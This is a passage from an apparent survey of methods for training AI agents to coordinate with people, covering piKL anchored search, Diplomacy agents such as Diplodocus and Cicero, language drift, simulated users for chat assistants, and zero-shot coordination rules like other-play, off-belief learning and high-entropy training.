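A learner trained as a best response to a clone may discover strange actions that happen to make the clone play better but would confuse a person. Such actions are absent from the clone's training data, so its reaction to them is little evidence of how a person would react. To discourage them, the designer can penalize the learner for departing from what people usually do.

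Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method of this kind called piKL. It starts from an *anchor policy* τ, normally a clone of human play, and gives player i the utility

Uᵢ(π) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the ordinary reward, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

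D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

It is zero if the two policies are identical, and becomes large if the agent often takes actions that people almost never take.

To choose a move, the program simulates many rounds of play among the possible moves. In round t it gives each action a probability proportional to

exp{ [Qᵗ⁻¹(a) + λ log τ(a)] / (κₜ₋₁ + λ) },

where Qᵗ⁻¹(a) is the average reward that the action would have earned against the other players' choices so far. The number κ shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue, which leaves a simpler rule:

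π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

The agent starts from the human probabilities and shifts them towards actions with higher values. Suppose people choose a habitual action 90% of the time and an alternative 10%, and the agent estimates the values of these actions at 1.0 and 1.1. With λ = 0.1, the odds are 0.9 × e¹⁰ to 0.1 × e¹¹, or about 9 to 2.7, so the agent chooses the habitual action 77% of the time.

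| λ | Probability of the habitual action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The agent is almost a clone when λ is large and pursues even slight gains when λ is small. The two actions are equally likely at λ ≈ 0.046.

If the two values were equal, the exponential factors would cancel and the agent would copy the human probabilities exactly, for any λ. The anchor therefore has the most influence when neither action has a higher expected reward. On the narrow road from the first section, suppose that 90% of people swerve left. Swerving left then earns 0.9 on average and swerving right earns 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the agent is almost 27,000 times as likely to swerve left as right. The human data determine which convention the agent adopts, and the reward makes the agent follow it more reliably than people do.

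Jacob and colleagues proved that the divergence from the anchor eventually cannot exceed D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the player's possible reward. This limit is loose when λ is small, so researchers have to test in each game whether an anchored agent still plays like a person.

### Skill beyond the recordings

A common objection to imitation is that a copy can't be better than the original, and in chess it is often worse. Each Maia program learned from about ten million games to predict the moves of players at a particular level. The strongest program, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, is clearly weaker than they are except in the fastest games. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the lack of planning in a plain clone, since strong players plan.

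Adding a search that looked ahead while staying close to the clone raised the accuracy of predicting these players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, the accuracy for professional players rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the programs with search also won more than 85% of their games against the plain clones. In Diplomacy without messages, anchored search with λ = 0.1 matched the clone's accuracy and scored 1.4 times as much.

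Starting from human play is not enough. DORA, the self-play agent from the previous section, gave its highest probability to the orders human players chose only 29.1% of the time. For the version whose training started from human games, the figure was just 37.8%. Without a penalty for departing from human play, further training had pulled that version away from it.

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to Hanabi in three steps. First, they used anchored search to generate 250,000 games at different strengths and trained a better model of human players on them. Second, they trained a best response to this model, with a penalty for departing from the original clone. Third, the agent searched ahead before each move during actual games, mainly to avoid serious mistakes in positions it had never seen.

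They compared this agent, called piKL3, with an ordinary best response to the original clone. The ordinary agent averaged 23.19 points out of 25 with the clone and 16.73 with 56 volunteers of mixed ability, though the second figure includes games with beginners that scored 0. The same volunteers averaged 17.18 with piKL3 and 14.54 with human experts they didn't know. The standard errors, between 1.3 and 1.5 points, are too large to show which partner was best.

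In a second experiment, with expert players only, piKL3 averaged 22.23 and the ordinary agent 21.21. The experts reached a perfect score in 32% of their games with piKL3 and 23% with the ordinary agent. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). Training with a clone of human players clearly produced usable Hanabi partners, but the evidence that the anchor improved them is weaker.

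### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested anchored learning on a larger scale with Diplodocus, their 2022 agent for Diplomacy without messages. They kept most of DORA's training procedure but replaced its equilibrium calculation with a version of piKL that uses several values of λ. Diplodocus models some players as sticking closely to human habits and others as departing from them to gain an advantage. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, so it follows human habits less closely than it predicts people will. The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, and Diplodocus-High modeled everyone as staying closer to human play.

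They then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI agent and six human players, who knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. The organisers paid the human players by the hour so that nobody would profit from colluding. An average player would score about 14.3%.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Elo rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
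| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games. The ranking includes everyone who played at least five games and uses Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and each named one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

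The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, which is good evidence that human data helped. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and the best response to a clone is less than one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the tournament does not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly separate it from the best response to a clone. The difference between those two programs was clearer in tests among AI agents, where both versions of Diplodocus scored at least 28% against a mixed group of programs and the best response scored 18%.

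Later in 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which played the full game of Diplomacy and negotiated with people in English. It combined a language model trained on messages from human games with planning based on piKL. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero didn't have to invent a language because it had learned one from human messages, but keeping to that language during further training is a separate problem.

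### When agents drift away from English

Researchers at Facebook had run into this problem five years earlier. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them. They trained a model to imitate these conversations, then had two copies practise negotiating with each other. When both copies learned from the results, their messages diverged from human language, a problem now known as *language drift*.

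To prevent it, Lewis and colleagues froze one copy, which imitated human negotiators, and trained only the other. After every four updates to improve its deals, they made one to make it imitate human conversations.

The model still adapted too closely to its frozen partner. The strongest version, which also simulated possible continuations before it replied, averaged 8.3 points out of 10 against the clone and reached agreement in 94% of conversations. With people, it averaged 4.6 and reached agreement in 57%, whereas the plain clone had averaged 4.7 and reached agreement in 77%. Training had made the model a tougher negotiator without earning it more points with people, apparently because they were less willing than the clone to accept its terms.

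A fluent sentence can also drift in meaning. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used two constraints on agents that had first learned natural language. Rewarding sentences that a language model found likely preserved the grammar, and tying words to images helped to preserve what the words referred to. The combination worked best. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate the copy's output. This reduced drift and improved performance on the task.

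Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, connect drift with Carroll and colleagues' results in Overcooked. A speaker and a listener that learn at the same time can adapt to each other in ways nobody else shares. The method that worked best with human listeners let a language model propose sentences and used the task reward only to choose among them, so the reward could not change the language.

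Drift has become a concern again with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train these models on problems whose final answers a program can check, and the reward depends only on the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested how well separately trained models could follow one another's reasoning. They trained three small models on school mathematics, with five runs per method. They then gave part of the reasoning from each run to the models from the other four runs, which had to predict the final answer.

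Llama and Gemma runs trained on final answers had more trouble following each other than runs trained to imitate written solutions. Each run trained on final answers seems to have developed its own way of reasoning, much as pairs of agents develop private codes. The third model, Qwen, showed the opposite pattern. It could already solve many of the problems, so it had less need to find new ways of reasoning.

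Sullivan and Koller also proved that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift includes changes in the probabilities of the final answers, so the theorem doesn't show that keeping the reasoning readable must reduce reward. They did not test how much a limit would lower reward in practice.

### The cost and limits of human recordings

An anchor can't provide information that the recordings lack, and good recordings are often scarce. Hu and colleagues had about 240,000 games of Hanabi from a popular website, but few cooperative tasks have an archive of that size. They say the main limitation of their method is that it needs so much data. They also needed 500 graphics processors for 42 hours to generate the additional games.

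Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, tested cloning with a small amount of data spread over many situations. They generated one game in each of 40 Overcooked kitchens, using a simulated human as both players, and trained clones on half of the games. The clones received the full state of the kitchen because it was impractical to hand-pick features for about 10¹³ possible layouts. In five test kitchens, pairs of plain clones delivered no soup.

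The plain clone predicted the simulated human's actions fairly well, yet agents trained with it did even worse than agents trained by self-play. The simulated human waited in about 55% of time steps because the game moved so fast, and the clone's prediction error was low largely because it often predicted waiting. A model can therefore score well on accuracy and still be useless as a training partner.

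Yang and colleagues fixed this by training a network in self-play first and then adjusting it to the human data. Because the network could already make soup, the clone only had to learn from the 20 games how the simulated human differed from an expert. Agents trained with the improved clones did best in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. The researchers did not confirm the result with real people. Like Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, the result suggests that self-play can greatly reduce the amount of human data a learner needs.

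Recordings also come from particular people. In Hu and colleagues' first Hanabi experiment, the volunteers who called themselves experts averaged 23.14 points with other experts but 19.29 with piKL3. Experts tend to follow a few well-known sets of conventions and to play on websites other than the one that supplied the data. An agent anchored to the average player may therefore play poorly with a community that has its own conventions.

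Another disadvantage of a fixed clone is that it doesn't learn. People adjust to a partner within minutes, as they did in Carroll and colleagues' study, but an agent trained with a fixed clone never has a partner that adjusts. It therefore can't learn, for example, that a human partner would quickly pick up a better way of working.

The anchor can make that problem worse. Suppose people take the usual action 90% of the time and a better one only 0.1% of the time. Under the piKL rule, the better action's estimated value must be about 6.8λ higher before the agent takes it as often as the usual one. This threshold is sensible if the apparent improvement comes from a flaw in the clone, but it holds the agent back if people would welcome the change. Choosing λ means deciding how much to trust the program's estimates over human habit, which can't be determined from the recordings alone.

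### Simulated users for language-model assistants

Developers now face the same choice when they train chat assistants for long conversations. Real users are too slow and expensive for millions of practice conversations, so a second language model often plays the user. Developers can instruct that model to act like a person, or train it on what real users wrote.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Then 283 people talked to the resulting assistants and chose between them.

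The assistant trained with the role-playing model learned to earn higher rewards from its practice partner, but the improvement didn't carry over to people. They preferred it to the untrained assistant in 51% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the human-based simulator won 58% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57% with the one trained on role-play.

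In automated tests on real users' requests, more realistic role-play helped. Assistants did better if their practice conversations began with a real user's message, and better still if the simulator played varied characters, such as an impatient user. None did as well as the assistant whose simulator had learned from human messages. Using a larger role-playing model did not clearly improve results further, but using a larger simulator trained on human messages did. The human data made the most difference in open-ended work such as creative writing. It made no significant difference in mathematics or programming, where there is usually a correct answer and less depends on the user.

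Other work confirms that role-playing models are unusually easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and rarely objected when the assistant made a mistake. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to human customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in writing and programming tasks, and takes a first step towards narrowing it by combining simulators whose behaviour is complementary.

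Zhou and colleagues found that four models that specialists had built to simulate users or imitate human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models. This seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' results. But these models were small, and they were tested on playing customers with detailed instructions, which is quite different from reproducing ordinary chats. Human data from one setting may not transfer well to another. Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely the simulators resembled people, while Suh and colleagues measured how much people liked the assistants trained with them, so a simulator could score poorly on resemblance and still be a useful practice partner.

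## The view that a better training rule can replace human data

People often coordinate when they first meet, though they have no recordings of each other. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that general principles lead people to compatible choices even when they reason separately. If researchers could build those principles into a training rule, agents could learn to work with strangers in a new task without data on how people do it.

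Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for instance, don't have to gamble on left or right, because they can slow down. Suppose both drivers receive the number in the cell:

| | left | right | slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **left** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **right** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **slow down** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with these payoffs, though not the story about drivers. Self-play leads to "both left" or "both right", which earn 2. If separate training runs split evenly between the two, drivers from different runs average 0 when they meet. A driver who slows down earns 1 with anyone. Slowing down is the only option without a mirror image, so it can be identified from the payoffs alone. Such options are hard to find in large games, where nobody can spot them in a table.

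### Agreeing on a learning rule

Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a formal problem in their 2020 paper. For example, several firms might build self-driving cars that will meet in traffic situations nobody can list in advance. The firms are allowed to agree on a learning rule, a procedure that takes the description of any cooperative game and returns a joint policy. They are not allowed to agree on how to play a particular game, and they share no names for its actions, so nobody can propose "always pull lever 3". Each firm uses the rule to train a whole team on its own, then picks one member to play with the other firms' agents. The best rule is the one whose separately trained agents score highest together.

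The standard illustration is a game with ten levers. Two players each pull one without seeing what the other does. If they pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

- *Self-play* always settles on a lever worth 1, because two players who train together can learn to match on it. Players from separate runs choose the same one of the nine with probability 1/9, so they average 0.11.
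- *Worst-case play* spreads the choices so that every lever the partner might pull promises the same return. The player pulls each lever worth 1 with probability 0.099 and the tenth with probability 0.110, which guarantees about 0.099.
- *A best response to a population of self-play agents* is to pull one of the nine levers worth 1, which again earns 0.11.
- *Pulling the tenth lever* earns 0.9 if the partner has reasoned in the same way.

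The tenth lever is the best choice for two strangers who know they are strangers, though no self-play team would choose it. It scores nothing with a partner trained by ordinary self-play. The formal problem avoids this risk by assuming that everyone follows the same rule, which is a strong assumption to make about people.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues propose a rule called *other-play*, which uses the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a way of renaming the game's situations, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the road game, one can swap the names "left" and "right". In the ten-lever game, one can shuffle the nine levers worth 1 in any order, but the tenth has to stay in place because its reward is different.

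Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the reward of two players who trained together. Other-play maximises

J_OP(π) = average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the renaming φ. In the road game, a team that always swerves left scores 2 if the names stay the same and −2 if they swap, for an average of 0. A team that slows down scores 1 either way. In the ten-lever game, "always pull lever 3" meets a partner who may be pulling any of the nine, so it scores 0.11, while the tenth lever scores 0.9.

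Renaming things in the same way for both players never changes the result, so randomly renaming one player's policy gives the same average score as renaming each player's separately. The other-play score therefore equals the cross-play score of firms that all found the same solution but have no common names for its parts. Hu and colleagues argued that no rule can do better, because without shared names any rule must be equally likely to produce each renamed version of a policy, and other-play selects the policy that scores highest under that constraint.

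At the start of every game, the training program randomly picks a renaming for each player. For Hanabi, it shuffles the names of the five colours, which can be arranged in 120 ways. One player's red may be the other's blue, and the program translates between them so the game still works. An agent can no longer teach its partner that "red" means "play your newest card", because the partner receives a different colour each time. The program can't shuffle the numbers, because their order matters, so hints about numbers can still carry extra meanings.

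Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. They also tried adding an auxiliary task in which the agent predicts which of its own cards it could play or discard. For each version, they trained twelve agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Cross-play score |
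|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Both additions hardly lowered the agents' scores with their training partners and greatly raised their scores with other partners. The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores more than other-play alone did, although nobody had designed it for this purpose. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions.

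Some private codes survived other-play's shuffling of names. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Renaming the colours doesn't affect this rule because it treats them all alike, yet a partner from another training run could easily attach a different meaning to colour hints. Other-play removes conventions that depend on arbitrary names, but a game can have many other conventions.

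### When the symmetries are unknown or not enough

The designer must also know the symmetries before training starts, and these are obvious in Hanabi but less so in a kitchen. In the simpler Demo Cook kitchen of Overcooked V2, where only one cook sees the recipe, Gessler and colleagues applied other-play by swapping the names of the ingredients. According to the figures Chirra and colleagues list, this raised the cross-play score only from 36 to 47.

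In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) found one reason other-play had scored lower when agents saw the kitchen on a fixed map. The agents had formed conventions tied to positions on the map, which swapping ingredients could not remove. With a view centred on the cook, other-play reached 116.8. Most of the improvement came from the new view, since ordinary self-play also reached 104.2 with it. The 12.6-point gap between the two methods is smaller than the self-play score's standard error of 17.8.

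A program could try to discover the symmetries itself. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, note that finding the exact symmetries can be computationally infeasible in large games, and propose learning a broader class. They look for renamings that turn one best joint policy into another, even if the renaming changes the course of the game. Suppose two players can earn a point at once by matching on one action, or a step later by matching on another. The two actions are not strictly symmetric because they lead to different situations, but the total is the same, so separately trained teams may well choose differently.

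Agents trained with these learned renamings coordinated better across runs than agents trained with exact symmetries. However, the renamings are only approximate, and Forkel and colleagues point out that the search may miss some exact symmetries.

In some games, removing arbitrary conventions leaves the players with nothing to coordinate on. Benintendi and colleagues built one in which two players have seven steps to point at cards, then each privately picks one of five, and the picks must match. Self-play agents matched perfectly with their training partners but only at chance with others. Agents trained with other-play matched only at chance even with their training partners, because other-play removed conventions such as "always pick green" without supplying a replacement.

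People might solve this problem by watching where the other person looks. Benintendi and colleagues therefore let each agent see which part of the scene its partner's network was attending to. They also trained each agent to attend to the cards its partner would attend to next. With both additions, agents from separate runs picked the same card 82% of the time. Seeing the partner's attention without the extra training did not help. The method makes coordination possible during the game, but it assumes that partners can read each other's attention, and the researchers tested it only between AI agents.

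### Off-belief learning

A year after other-play, several of the same researchers proposed a rule that needs no list of symmetries. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) focus on how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. Their example is a small game now usually called Cat and Dog.

Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can turn a light bulb on or leave it off, which neither gains nor loses points, or end the game and gain 1 point. She can also lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal too. If the game continues, Bob can name the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain 0.5.

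Self-play produces one of two codes, "on means cat" or "on means dog", and either earns 10. When Alice and Bob come from separate runs, their codes match only half the time, so the average score is 0. Removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any Bob who names the animal he sees.

Off-belief learning starts from a fixed *reference policy* π₀, usually one that acts at random. The new policy, π₁, interprets every past action as if π₀ had chosen it, but expects everyone to follow π₁ from now on. In Cat and Dog this leads to the following reasoning:

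1. Bob sees that the light is on. A random Alice would turn it on as often for a cat as for a dog, so the light tells him nothing.
2. A guess is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 on average. Bob does better to take the 0.5.
3. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the animal. That information is grounded, so he can name the animal and earn 10 whatever he believes about Alice.
4. Alice expects Bob to act in this way. Using the light is worth 0.5 to her, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 5, so she removes it.

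The difference between past and future is essential here. An older approach, the *cognitive hierarchy*, trains each new policy as a best response to simpler players. At the first level, it assumes that the partner will act at random in the future as well. If Bob acted at random, he would not use what he saw of the animal, so Alice ends the game for 1 point. At higher levels, the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment immediately adopted arbitrary light codes and never discovered the barrier.

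The general rule gives each action a probability

π₁(a | h) ∝ exp(Q(a | h)/T),

where h is everything the player has seen and done so far. Q(a | h) is the expected reward of action a if everyone has followed π₀ up to now and will follow π₁ afterwards. T is a small positive number that controls how strongly the policy favours the best action.

For a given π₀ and T, this rule has exactly one solution. In self-play, the best policy depends on what signals mean, and their meaning depends on the policy, so more than one policy can be consistent with the meanings it creates. In off-belief learning, π₀ fixes the meaning of every past action before training begins. The formula then determines the last move of the game, which settles the value of the move before it, and so on back to the start. Two designers who start with the same π₀ and T should therefore reach the same policy.

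Hanabi is too large for that calculation. Hu and colleagues first trained a network to guess a player's own cards as if π₀ had made all earlier moves. At each turn, the program draws a possible hand from this guess, simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply, and learns from the simulated result. The method requires a simulator that can restart from any imagined position, and many real tasks don't have one.

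With a random π₀, the agents averaged 20.92 points with their training partners and 20.85 in cross-play. They knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. Players can thus earn nearly 21 of the 25 points in Hanabi without reading extra meaning into a hint.

Higher scores require players to infer more from a hint than its literal content, and the method adds this inference in controlled steps. Each trained policy becomes the reference policy for the next round of training. A level-1 player who is told "green" learns only that the card is green. A level-2 player also takes into account that a level-1 partner tends to point out useful cards, and infers that this one is probably useful. Cross-play scores rose to 23.24 at level 2 and 23.76 at level 4, compared with 21.77 for other-play with the same kind of network.

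Separate runs can diverge at higher levels because small errors at one level grow at the next. This happened even in Cat and Dog, where some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them well.

The guarantee also requires players to take turns. If they move at the same time and only once, there are no earlier moves to interpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play. A designer can put the moves in an artificial order and hide the first player's move from the second, but this would not solve the ten-lever game. The second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random. The expected score would be 0.10 for each lever worth 1 and only 0.09 for the tenth, so the second player would choose among the nine, and the team would average 0.11.

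Hu and colleagues say that their method misses major features of human coordination. For example, Hanabi players try to discard predictably, and people often introduce conventions mid-game. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) used the off-belief levels to compare the conventions of people and AI agents, and found that depth of reasoning alone does not explain the difference. Adding more levels may therefore never produce human play.

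### High-entropy training

Forkel and colleagues reported a much simpler remedy in 2025, which needs neither known symmetries nor a reference policy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

Entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if all actions are equally likely. Standard training methods already add a small entropy bonus, multiplied by a number α, so that agents keep trying different actions. The researchers made α much larger than usual. After training, they switched each agent to its *greedy* version, which always takes the trained policy's most likely action.

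In the road game, a large α keeps both drivers close to random. Against a random partner, swerving left or right earns (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average, while slowing down earns 1. Each driver therefore comes to favour slowing down slightly, and the greedy version always slows down. In the experiments, separately trained drivers started to agree once α passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. At lower values, they committed to left or right, and drivers from different runs clashed.

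Forkel and colleagues proved that every cooperative game has such a threshold. Above it, training can settle on only one policy. Applying a symmetry of the game to that policy gives a policy on which training could also settle, so the two must be the same. The policy therefore respects every symmetry of the game, including those the designer has never noticed.

The theorem covers an idealised form of training that keeps a separate set of probabilities for every situation and improves them in exact, infinitely small steps. An earlier version also claimed convergence for ordinary training, which takes larger steps based on noisy estimates. The researchers withdrew that part of the proof after finding a mistake in it, though they still think the claim is true.

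The experiments used ordinary neural networks and a standard self-play algorithm, with striking results in Hanabi:

| Number of players | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, higher α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 |

The higher α was 0.08 in the five-player game and 0.05 in the other games. In the two-player game, the agents scored 24.48 with their training partners and almost as much with others. Their cross-play score was slightly above the 24.30 of the best off-belief agents, which took six times as long to train. Each figure comes from only four or five training runs, but the differences between low and high α are far too large to be due to chance.

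Changing one setting nearly eliminated the incompatible conventions that had looked like an inevitable product of self-play in older Hanabi experiments. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) had already reported that a more random training partner pushes an agent towards grounded information, but researchers had rarely tested large entropy bonuses. Forkel and colleagues report that earlier Overcooked studies kept the bonus's weight, α, at or below 0.1, while cross-play in their own Overcooked tests sometimes kept improving up to 0.5.

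High-entropy training is also a stronger baseline for new methods. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that its agents lost less performance than standard ones when they changed partners in a reduced form of Hanabi. But the standard agents had an entropy bonus of only 0.001, so the comparison doesn't show how the new rule compares with high-entropy training.

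High entropy fails when a good solution requires a partner to be reliable. Forkel and colleagues show this with a version of Cat and Dog in which Bob gets 1 point for declining to guess. If the penalty for removing the barrier is 3 points, high-entropy agents learn to remove it and earn 7. If the penalty is 8, removing the barrier would still be the best plan for strangers because it returns 2 points, but the agents never learn it. At low α, they use incompatible light codes. At high α, Bob acts too randomly for Alice to count on him to name the animal in front of him, so she ends the game for 1 point.

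The same weakness appears in the ten-lever game. An agent with a nearly random partner earns an average of about 0.09 by choosing the tenth lever and about 0.10 by choosing any other, so the tenth becomes its least likely choice. High-entropy training therefore fails to find the tenth lever, which is the answer other-play was designed to find.

Yokai, the game of face-down cards, remains difficult for all of these rules. Chirra and colleagues list the following scores for two players and nine cards, with the agents able to see every colour they have already looked at:

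| Training rule | Score with training partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

When the agents had to remember the colours themselves, those trained with other-play scored 0.0 even with their training partners. Forkel and colleagues found that a large enough α closes the gap between the two scores in Yokai, but only at values where the agents no longer learn to play effectively. In the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, other-play agents scored between 121 and 175 with their training partners but between −11 and 62 in cross-play.

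### Several best answers

Treutlein and colleagues raised a more basic objection to other-play. Hu and colleagues' proof assumed that only one policy achieves the highest other-play score. If several do, separate training runs may produce different ones, and the resulting agents may again fail to coordinate with each other.

Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled. Neither lever stands out, so the first choice has to be random. If the players fail to match, nothing distinguishes one player from the other, and they have to choose at random again. If they do match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever.

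Each plan earns an average of 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, because the players match in the first round half the time and are then certain to score a point in the second. Renaming the levers doesn't affect either plan, since "the same lever as before" means the same thing whatever the levers are called. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the average drops to −0.5. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents with other-play on this game, different runs learned different plans. They suggest that the same problem may explain why the basic version of other-play has a gap of more than eight points between its two scores in Hanabi.

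Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play is optimal in the formal problem once it includes a *tie-breaking function*, which assigns a number to every policy without using any names. Each designer keeps the policy with the highest number among those that are best under other-play. In their experiments, every designer used the same randomly initialised neural network to compute the numbers. With up to 32 trained policies to choose from, cross-play scores came close to the theoretical maximum.

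The random network has nothing to do with levers, so the choice between repeating and switching is arbitrary. Firms that can agree on such a network could just as well agree on any other arbitrary convention. Zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude such agreements, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the formal problem does not capture its purpose.

Some tie-breaks are easier to defend. A preference for simplicity would favour repeating over switching, and most people might share it. If the designers have a central authority, it could recommend one function to everybody. But a tie-break can only choose among policies with the highest other-play score, and sometimes none of them is sensible.

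Treutlein and colleagues constructed a game to show this. It resembles the two-lever game, but in a third round one player also gets a small task. The task has nothing to do with matching levers, but it makes the two players distinguishable. Other-play can now use this difference to decide which player should switch after a failed match. Doing so scores higher than choosing at random, so every optimal policy does it. But a stranger has no reason to expect the player with the extra task either to switch or to stay.

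Treutlein and colleagues proposed a looser version of the problem, in which designers may share general ideas for an algorithm but no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and leave the formal definition to others.

Experiments that vary only the random seed do not test this version, because all the agents come from the same code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues made a first attempt to test it in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), using other-play in Yokai. They created 22 implementations that differed in network design and other technical details, trained eight agents with each, and discarded the 11 implementations whose agents played poorly with their own partners. Among the rest, agents from different implementations scored an average of 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same implementation.

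Small technical choices did not create new incompatibilities, which is encouraging for other-play. However, one team made all the variations and used the same list of symmetries throughout. Independent firms might disagree about which symmetries a game has, or describe the game differently.

### What names and agreements add

None of these rules uses the names of things. Hu and colleagues excluded names so that designers could not settle a game by picking a label. People routinely use names to coordinate, as Schelling's focal points illustrate.

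Respecting a symmetry can even make an agent act less like people do. Left and right are symmetric in the road game, so an agent trained with other-play has to treat them alike and slow down. In Britain, both drivers would keep left without slowing, and an agent that followed this convention could score 2 instead of 1.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) describe the meaning of words as an additional basis for coordination that has been difficult for traditional learning agents to use. Language models can read the words, but the models in the study used them inconsistently.

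People also make agreements before they start playing. Hanabi players often decide to follow a published set of conventions, and football players in a park settle who will be in goal. Even if they have never played together, they do not have to work out everything from the rules of the game. Chirra and colleagues point out that the usual formulation of zero-shot coordination leaves out such agreements. An other-play agent cannot take one in, even if its partner explains the whole convention before the game starts.

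## The view that varied partners and environments are enough

Other-play and off-belief learning prepare an agent for a partner that uses the same learning rule, but people don't use that rule. Another approach is to prepare it for many kinds of partner. An agent that has practised with cooks who circle the kitchen in either direction, favour different pots, and play well or badly should be able to treat a person as just one more kind of partner.

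Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, write the goal as

arg max E[J(π, h)], with h drawn from P,

where P is the distribution of policies that human partners follow. Nobody knows P, so designers replace it with P̂, a distribution of simulated partners. The missing information about people has become a choice of P̂.

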